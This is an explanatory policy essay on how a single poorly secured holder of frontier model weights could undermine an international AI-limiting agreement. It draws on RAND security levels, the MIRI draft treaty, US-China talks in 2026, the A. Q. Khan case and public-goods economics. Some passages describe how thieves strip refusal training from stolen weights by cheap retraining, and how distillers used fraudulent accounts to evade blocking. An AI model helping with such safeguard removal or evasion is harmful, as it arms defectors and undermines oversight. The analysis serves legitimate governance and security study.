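# Weakest-link security among signatories to an international AI agreement

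## What an AI agreement has to keep secure

The weakest-link argument holds that an international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence protects its members only as well as the least secure member guards its most capable models. Suppose five states agree to stop building AI systems beyond a certain level of ability. Four of them guard the powerful models they already have with isolated networks, vetted staff and armed guards. The fifth lacks the money or skill to do this, and an intruder copies its best model and takes the copy abroad. A group that never signed the agreement now has a capability that the five meant to keep among themselves, even though no member broke its promise.

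A *party* is a state that has ratified the agreement and is bound by its promises. The models themselves are kept by *holders*, meaning any company, government body or data centre that has a usable copy of a frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time). One party may have a dozen holders in its territory and another none. A *defector* is a state or group, inside the agreement or outside it, that pursues what the agreement forbids. The intruder may be a defector or may only sell to one. The fifth state was careless, but it is not a defector.

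### Weights, chips and know-how

The intruder copied a file of numbers. Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the *weights*, until its output improves. The finished weights contain what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, concentrates on them because they are the product of all the earlier spending on chips, data and better methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the file avoids that spending and needs only two more things. The first is enough computing power to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The second is the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit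 together, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

Model weights are quick and easy to copy. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, and one terabyte crosses a one-gigabit-per-second line in a little over two hours. Their size helps the defender somewhat, because a large file is easier to notice and stop on its way out than a small secret, but it no longer helps once a copy has left. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, the thief can make more copies, and no inspector can establish that every copy has been erased. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

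Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes a model *open-weight*. Guarding any particular copy is then pointless, so the weakest-link argument applies only to models that their holders keep closed. Developers decide which models to close, and their choices change over time. Each model they close adds a set of weights that somebody has to guard. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed in late 2026.

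Chips are easier to control because they are physical and expensive, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. Frontier training takes thousands of them, so an inspector can count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases much of its verification on these properties.

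Training know-how is at the other extreme. A follow-up report from RAND describes it as scattered across code, documents, conversations and human expertise, and therefore far harder to contain than weights, which an owner can secure in one place. An engineer can memorise an architecture but not a trillion weights. But stolen know-how is less useful to a thief, who still has to get the chips and data and do the training. Stolen weights are central to the argument because they are as easy to move as a document and are ready to use.

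### The kinds of agreement at issue

Proposals differ in what they would let developers do, and therefore in what there would be to steal. A *halt* stops work on more capable models, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. A *cap on training compute* allows development as long as making a model takes no more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *Licensed development* lets approved developers continue, perhaps well past today's frontier, if they follow common rules.

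Under a pure halt, the stock of weights worth stealing is fixed on the day the halt begins. Licensing lets that stock grow, and each new model is more valuable to steal than the last. A cap slows the growth but doesn't end it, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year.

Their draft, from November 2025, is a halt that works mainly through a cap. The aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define loosely as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks and which they think could lead to human extinction. They would keep the halt in place for decades if need be. They measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform:

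| Total operations in a training run | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The draft sets a tighter limit of 10^23 operations on further training of models that predate the agreement. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times what the draft would allow for a new model. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They would also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise let developers train more capable models under the same cap each year.

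To enforce the cap, the draft requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to sit in a monitored facility. The arithmetic behind that figure is simple enough. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a forbidden run would take

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years of uninterrupted work at full speed. A hidden cluster of that size is close to useless for training a frontier model. Running a finished one is another matter. The same sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, which is room for a model whose weights fill a terabyte. A limit that would keep a defector from training such a model would not, on its own, keep the same defector from running a stolen one.

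Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes no existing model could do catastrophic harm just by running. If one could, they write, governments would have to control the running of models as well as the training, and that would take more invasive measures than they propose. This is why they insist on stopping early. Developers have since trained much stronger models, and each one makes the assumption harder to rely on.

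The United States and China would lead the coalition. The two would form its first Executive Council, which could add members later and would decide by consensus, so either could block the other. Each could also veto the decisions of a technical body that would track chips, verify their use and oversee the research restrictions. These two would be in charge partly because of their power and partly because of timing. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might buy six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. The draft therefore aims to include every country, and it would deny AI chips to states that stay out. Both estimates assume that rivals do their own research and training, and a rival with a stolen copy of a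 model would need less time.

### Five security levels

The usual scale for security comes from RAND, which grades protection by the attacker it should stop. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the money, people, skill and infrastructure behind them. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed against the corresponding class.

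| Level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets and put moderate effort into any one of them |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

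*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes even the highest security level only as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

To assign defences to security levels, RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in, and some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give its owner complete remote control of a device. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and RAND assigned defences against a method to the lowest level whose attackers could use it. Eight of the methods are probably feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes. A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 therefore has to add defences against attacks that criminal gangs are unlikely to try.

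Those upper levels matter most for an agreement because a government that wants to defect can use its own intelligence services. RAND gives reasons to think that its scores understate the danger from such services. Several of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign thief, but the state that signs a treaty may be best placed to steal from holders on its own soil. RAND expects organisations to have a significantly harder time protecting themselves in countries whose intelligence services have a record of operating against domestic targets. Holders today are at quite different points on the scale, and in 2024 RAND thought that adequate protection would require investment well beyond what the field was on course to make.

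### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty of this kind exists, but Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. At a White House summit that week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The two official texts, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

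Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The theft of a frontier model seems an obvious candidate, but a government might badly want to hide such a theft from its main rival.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account had one line on AI, about communication, preventing security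 risks and keeping AI under human control. Thorbecke, who reports both accounts, was unimpressed and expects more from each side's self-interest than from any accord between leaders. Bessent added one substantive point, that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these reported terms requires either country to meet a security standard for its models. The politics around them also work against such a requirement. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the interview that AsiaOne carried, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the US Commerce Department moved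 to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Floors, help and exclusion

Someone who accepts the weakest-link argument can respond in three ways. The parties can set a *security floor*, a minimum level of protection that every holder under the agreement must maintain. The stronger parties can give the weaker ones money, equipment or trained people to help protect their models. Or the agreement can exclude those who fall short by denying them frontier weights. In the case of the five states, a floor would have forbidden the fifth from keeping its best model behind weak defences, help from the other four might have provided better ones, and exclusion would have prevented it from having the model at all.

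## How a theft from one party can defeat the agreement for all

If an intruder steals a copy of the best model from one of five signatory states, the agreement is still intact, because the other four have the same models and commitments as before. To defeat the agreement, someone has to run the copy, remove its developer's safeguards, and use it to do harm or to build something stronger. The other four states then have to decide that restraint is no longer in their interest. Each step takes resources beyond the stolen file, so the process can fail at several points.

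What must happen after a theft for the agreement to fail depends on what the parties fear. If they mainly fear that terrorists will use AI to make weapons, the agreement has failed as soon as a terrorist has a working copy without safeguards. An agreement to prevent superintelligence can survive that, because the stolen model is no more capable than the ones the parties had agreed to allow. It fails if the thief uses the copy to develop more capable AI, or if the parties leave because they expect someone to do so.

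### From a stolen file to a stronger model

Running the copy takes chips, electricity and a few engineers who know how to spread a large model across many processors. The sixteen-chip cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored has enough memory for a terabyte of weights, but it could serve only a small team. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable downloadable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Almost any government could afford that, though most individuals could not.

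The owner of a model can shut it off if the owner hosts it, but can do nothing about a copy on someone else's chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives an example of such a shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, but this would not have stopped a stolen copy from running.

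Developers could in principle keep thieves from running stolen models by making models that run only on particular hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) catalogued measures that could support a halt and graded how ready each one was. They gave hardware-specific models the lowest grade, for ideas that lack even a working prototype. They gave security for model weights the middle grade, for measures that need significant work before anyone can use them.

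A thief can easily get around a model's safeguards. Some are filters that run on the developer's servers, so they aren't stolen with the weights. Others are refusal behaviours trained into the weights, which further training can remove. This retraining requires some skill and a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. Barnett and colleagues list models that resist such retraining as a possible defence, but they also give this idea their lowest grade.

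Getting ahead of everyone else is much harder. The weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it, so a thief who wants to make a better one needs training methods, data, experienced engineers and a lot of chips. The stolen model may itself supply some of the missing engineering skill. It also spares the thief the most expensive stage of the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. The MIRI draft would limit such further training of older models to 10^23 operations. A hidden cluster of sixteen H100 chips, working at full speed, would reach that limit in

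10^23 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 seconds,

or about ten weeks. Nothing technical would stop it there, so a theft weakens the chip controls as well as the secrecy of the model.

The most worrying use of a stolen model is to have it do AI research. A few copies might help a small team, and thousands running experiments could speed up a whole national programme. Running thousands would require a data centre, however, which an inspector has a fair chance of finding. Chip controls are still sometimes evaded. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a senior American official who said in February 2026 that the US government believed the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

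The final step, in which governments leave the agreement, depends on whether they believe a theft has happened. An undiscovered theft can't cause anyone to leave, whatever else it leads to, but a false rumour of one might lead some governments to do so.

### How a pause preserves the value of stolen weights

When developers are racing, a stolen model becomes outdated. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a developer seven months behind steals the leader's newest model. It catches up immediately, but the leader keeps improving its models. If both would otherwise have progressed at the same pace, a year later the stolen model is twelve months behind the frontier and five months behind what the thief could have trained on its own by then. Unless the stolen model has sped up the thief's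 research, the thief has to steal again to catch up.

An agreement to halt development makes model weights a better target for theft. If the halt holds, a copy taken on the first day will still match the best model anywhere three years later. Thieves can therefore wait for a good opportunity, while holders have to guard the same file for as long as the halt lasts.

All this also assumes that training methods don't improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate the MIRI draft cites, a defector will need 27 times less of it after three years and might not have to steal anything.

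The wait is easy to work out. Let C be the number of operations that a model took to train when the halt began, and c the number that a defector can manage. The defector can match the model after t years, where

C ÷ 3^t = c, so t = ln(C/c) ÷ ln 3.

The table gives the result for several sizes of gap. The last column assumes that a ban on research slows the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, a figure chosen only to show how much the pace matters.

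| C divided by c | Years at threefold a year | Years at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 27 | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 13.1 |

A stolen model might have taken 10^26 operations to train. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity for a year perform about 5 × 10^23, or 200 times fewer, so a defector relying on a cluster of that size would have to wait nearly five years to train an equally able model. Law-abiding developers would have to wait a little over four years, because the MIRI draft caps training runs at 10^24 operations, a hundred times fewer than the original run. After that, a run at the cap would produce a model as able as the stolen copy.

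These figures are rough. The threefold estimate describes a period in which many researchers were free to run large experiments. A halt could slow progress by ending some of those experiments and, if the research ban worked, removing many of the researchers. A stolen model could speed progress up. If it doubled the speed of a defector's research, and the rate of progress doubled too, the requirement would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the five-year wait would shrink to about two and a half years.

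Theft matters most in the early years of a halt. Later, the larger worry is that a defector will train its own model, which even perfect security for the old weights would not prevent. Still, a thief would avoid a five-year wait, which is a long time in this field.

### Getting there without stealing

A defector has no reason to steal a model that it can download, so theft is worth only the difference between the best closed model and the best open one, which can be small. Lawfare quotes DeepSeek's technical report on V4, which places the model "approximately three to six months" behind the frontier. A defector that can download such a model gains only a few months by stealing a better one, at least in a race.

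DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the future of such models depends a good deal on Beijing. In July 2026, the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. A week later, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. In August, however, Webster concluded that the government had not decided how to balance openness and control. Xi had just called for both in a single speech, and Chinese companies were still publishing their best models.

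October's draft rules are milder than the July reports suggested. China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, exempted technology that is already public, and told exporters to register any deals involving the listed technologies in the meantime. The restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 财新网 (Caixin), but companies that publish their models would get a licence automatically. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, by 谢 and 黄 (2026), reports that a ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that approval would come more or less on filing. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models as an online service.

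The outright ban in the draft is narrower. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure and central government work. The final rules could be stricter, but the draft does not support the claim that Beijing will force its leading commercial models to be closed.

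Companies may close their models anyway. In early December, DeepSeek published a policy that makes the release of a model's weights depend on how the model compares with others (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). The comparison covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek can publish it after the usual tests. If it is as strong or stronger, release requires further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee, which has at least seven members according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). If it matches the most capable closed models, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient safety margin. Testers must try models intended for release without the filters that protect the online service,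 since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

This is a real restriction, but its lower threshold moves whenever another company publishes a stronger model, which makes DeepSeek's next one easier to release. The most permissive developer therefore affects what the more careful ones will publish, even without a theft.

Distillation is slower than downloading a model and copies it less completely. The distiller asks someone else's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It needs a decent model to start with, chips for training and continued access to the other model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. New accounts replaced blocked ones within hours, according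 to Just Security, and the companies that supplied the accounts mixed the distillers' requests with unrelated traffic.

The US government made a similar accusation against China in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies, which Caixin Global (2026) lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

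The agencies work for one side of the rivalry, but their charge of large-scale distillation is specific. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory describes which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The claim that distillation is the core of the strategy is harder to establish. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers. It also puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. Distillation may have kept that gap from widening, but it has not closed it, because a distiller needs a better model to learn from and so has trouble passing the frontier.

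However, if the parties halted development but kept offering their best models to the public, an outsider with enough chips could close most of the gap by distillation alone. The copy might also be more dangerous to release than the original, because safeguards do not necessarily carry over to it.

Anyone with the chips and the staff can train a model independently, but most states are still far from being able to. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 which estimated that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent, leaving 12 per cent for everyone else. A state with a small part of that remainder would gain far more from a theft than China would.

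Theft is a secondary problem where developers publish near-frontier models or let anyone query the best ones without restriction, or where chips are uncontrolled. Strict security for model weights would add little to a loose agreement that left all of these gaps open. If an agreement closed them, theft would become the quickest way around it. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues pair security with limits on open release, and judge both essential to most plans for a halt.

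### What A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands

The best-known case of one careless holder arming several states involved Urenco, the consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together. Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can make either reactor fuel or the material for a bomb. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, took a job that included translation at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner.

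India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Within months Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. That autumn he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch. The Dutch authorities became suspicious, and in October 1975 his employer moved him to other work. He left for Pakistan in December with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said thirty years later that the authorities had wanted to arrest Khan but the CIA had asked them to let him go and keep watching him.

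Pakistan set up a laboratory for Khan in 1976. The laboratory enriched its first uranium in 1978 and was producing weapons-grade material by the early 1980s. By most estimates, Pakistan could assemble a bomb by the middle of that decade, roughly ten years after the theft. It first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The stolen designs were not enough by themselves. Pakistani agents spent years buying components from European firms, and US officials have long believed that China supplied a design for the bomb.

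Khan's network then began selling nuclear technology. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987. North Korea received centrifuges, probably in the late 1990s. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network was exposed, later put the number at nearly two dozen. Libya started buying in 1997, ordered thousands of machines and also received drawings of a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

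Pakistan, which had stolen the technology, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran, Libya and North Korea had promised under the treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and they were buying the stolen technology to break that promise.

In North Korea's case the centrifuge sales helped to end an agreement. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme under a 1994 deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and new reactors. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the international inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, the material the deal had restricted, rather than enriched uranium. How advanced the enrichment programme was in 2002 is still in dispute, and both governments had other complaints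 about the deal.

Weights differ from centrifuge designs in ways that mostly favour the thief. Khan stole designs, and Pakistan needed about a decade to turn them into machines, then uranium, then a weapon. Stolen weights are already a finished product, and a thief who has the chips could be running them within days. Other governments had years to stop Pakistan, even if they used that time badly. In 2003 they could stop a ship because centrifuges are heavy objects that have to be delivered, but stolen weights can be resold without shipping anything.

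The designs also kept their value for decades. Buyers still wanted 1970s centrifuges in the 1990s, and Iran began enriching uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006 with machines descended from them. In an AI race, a stolen model would not be worth selling after twenty years, and probably not after two. A long halt would help stolen weights keep their value longer, as the centrifuge designs did, and give a thief like Khan time to find customers.

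### Leaving the agreement after a theft

A party that learns of a theft may want to leave, depending on why it joined. A government that signed because it feared losing control of superintelligent AI has little reason to start building it just because someone has stolen a lesser model, but one that signed to stop its rivals from getting ahead has a strong reason to. Most governments would probably have both motives, and a theft would give officials who never liked the agreement a stronger argument against it.

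Finke's paper on exit conditions assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training, that some weaker AI powers have not, and that no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips. The great powers' main reason to comply would then be their reputation. Finke recommends a clause like the one in the NPT, which lets a state leave on three months' notice if it explains what extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Such clauses can also cause disputes. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

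Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outside state that was well behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to act before that state catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so Finke proposes four months' notice. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

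Finke's scenario is about chips, and applying it to stolen weights extends the argument. The reasoning still fits because an outsider suddenly catches up in both cases, but the timing is different. Construction is slow and visible from above, so it gives the signatories a warning. A thief who already has chips catches up on the day of the theft, perhaps long before anyone finds out. A party that discovers the theft and has to wait four months to leave might break the agreement instead. Yet a much shorter period would allow a government to leave over a false report before anyone had checked it. As a compromise, the agreement could let the parties raise the training limit together after a confirmed theft. Finke already envisages raising it in stages as the risks come under control, and a joint increase would at least keep the inspections and the remaining limits in place.

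Without an exit clause, a party that wanted to withdraw would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance to overtake the signatories. It would be harder to argue that a theft qualifies. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and governments have had years of public warnings about stolen weights. The change must also radically transform the parties' remaining obligations, but a cap on training would require the same of each party after a theft as before. The International Court of Justice has read the article narrowly, refusing in 1997 to let Hungary use it to end a treaty about dams on the Danube.

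Article 60 may be more useful. In treaties where a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, it lets any of the others suspend the treaty for itself. The article would probably apply if a party stole the weights. If an outsider stole them, it would apply only if the state that lost them had broken a promise of its own, and an agreement with no security requirements contains no such promise. Adding a promise to protect the weights would make carelessness a breach. This would give every party a reason to guard its models, and would also give the others a lawful way to suspend the agreement when one party fails to do so.

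## Is it really a weakest link? The arithmetic of shared security

How much one careless party matters depends on how the parties' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the general question in a 1983 article on public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer showed that contributions can combine in other ways, and that people's willingness to contribute depends on how they combine.

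Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each resident can build a dyke along his own stretch of coast, but once the sea comes over the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Everyone therefore gets only as much protection as the least industrious resident provides. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule and compared it with two others. In the table, g stands for what each person contributes and G for the protection everybody gets.

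| Rule | Protection | Result if four people contribute 3 and one contributes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | 13 |
| Weakest link | G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 1 |
| Best shot | G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 3 |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with a city's walls. The total-effort rule applies if the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. The weakest-link rule applies if the wall is uneven and its lowest point determines whether the defence succeeds. The best-shot rule applies if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

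Under total effort, someone who does nothing still benefits from what the neighbours have built, whereas on Anarchia anyone who leaves a gap floods his own land too. Hirshleifer concluded that people come closer to the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, and that they do worst under best shot, where everyone can wait for someone else to do the job. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, because a state that guards its models badly weakens its own protection along with everyone else's.

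Brooks doubts that even Anarchia fits the rule. A resident who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke around all of his land, including the inland side. Brooks's example is a square island that two people share equally. If a dyke along one side of the square costs 1, each owner can protect his own coast for 2, and a nervous owner can add an inland wall for another 1. His neighbour can then use that wall as well. Together they pay 5, when a joint dyke around the island would have cost 4, but the nervous owner stays dry whatever his neighbour does.

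A country's inland wall would be its own defences against whatever a thief does with a stolen model. A government can fix weak software or screen orders for dangerous biological materials, which helps even if its partners are careless. Such defences would be little use against superintelligence if it could lead to human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear. The island analogy therefore fits an agreement to prevent superintelligence better than one aimed at terrorists and hackers.

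### Who sets the level of effort

Varian applied Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of several programmers and administrators. Each agent i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The chance that it works, P(F), rises with the agents' combined effort F under whichever rule applies, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. On average, an agent can expect a payoff of

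P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ.

Varian then looked for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Under total effort, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost (v/c) does all the work. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is. The others match that agent's effort, because doing more would not make the system more reliable.

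A simple formula with the right shape, P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), shows how large the effect can be. With this formula, an agent who had the system to itself would choose the effort at which the chance of failure equals c/v. Say that state A values the agreement at 50 times its unit cost of security, so it would accept a 2 per cent chance of failure. State B's ratio is only 3⅓, and it would stop at 30 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule A stops there too. If the two had equal costs and chose an effort together, to get the largest total benefit after costs, the chance of failure would be

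(c + c) ÷ (50c + 3.33c) = 3.75 per cent.

B's preference leaves them with eight times that risk. B's ratio may be low because it cares little about the agreement or because it finds security expensive. Stronger parties can lower B's costs by sending money or engineers, but this will help less if B is indifferent.

The two states could also end up below B's preferred level. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither gains by making an effort, so zero effort is also an equilibrium, as is every matching level in between. Varian thinks the highest of these is the likely outcome because all the agents prefer it. He also shows that it is the only equilibrium when the agents act in turn and can see what the others have already done.

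His results on liability support writing a duty to protect weights into the agreement. Under the weakest-link rule, a court can produce the best level of effort by setting a standard of care and charging only those who fell below it, whereas making agents pay for failures regardless of fault does not, in general, produce that level. If everyone else meets the standard, an agent gains nothing by exceeding it and risks having to pay for everyone's losses by missing it, so meeting the standard is an equilibrium. Other equilibria remain, but a published standard makes it easier for everybody to settle on the same level. No court could make a government pay for a catastrophe, however, so the parties would need a lesser penalty, such as suspending the treaty.

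### Which rule fits AI

AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods, which lists securing nuclear materials and eradicating diseases as weakest-link problems. He thinks these problems call for universal minimum standards and sometimes shared financing. He puts nuclear non-proliferation in a separate category, mutual restraint, because countries provide it by not doing something. An agreement to limit AI would need both restraint and security, since the parties would have to stop building certain models and guard the ones they already have.

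*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, including several in China, applies Hirshleifer's three rules to AI safety in general. It classes common standards for assessing AI systems as a total-effort problem, because developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest unless many states take part. It classes basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in any one country could endanger all the others, much as an outbreak of disease can. The best-shot category covers breakthroughs that one team could make and everyone could use, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. For these, the paper suggests concentrating resources on a few hard problems and then distributing the solutions.

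Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could blur the responsibility of the few states and companies that build the most advanced systems. The weakest-link argument carries a similar risk, because it can draw attention to poor countries whose computer security is generally weak. Most of these countries have no frontier weights to lose, so the weak link that matters is among the few countries that have them.

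Protecting weights involves all three rules. Designing a secure data centre is close to a best-shot problem, since one skilled state could work out the plans and share them, lowering everybody else's costs. Gathering information about attackers is closer to a total-effort problem, since each party adds what it has seen. The weakest-link rule might apply to guarding, which has to happen at every site.

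### Five holders and the chance of a theft

A dyke either is or isn't high enough for a given flood, but even a well-defended holder has some chance of losing its weights. Let pᵢ be the chance that thieves succeed against holder i in a given year. If the thefts are independent, so that success against one holder makes success against another no more or less likely, the chance of at least one theft is

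1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The relevant risk is the probability of at least one theft, since a single stolen copy can arm a defector and a second copy of a similar model adds little. Every holder's risk affects this probability, so it doesn't depend only on the least secure holder.

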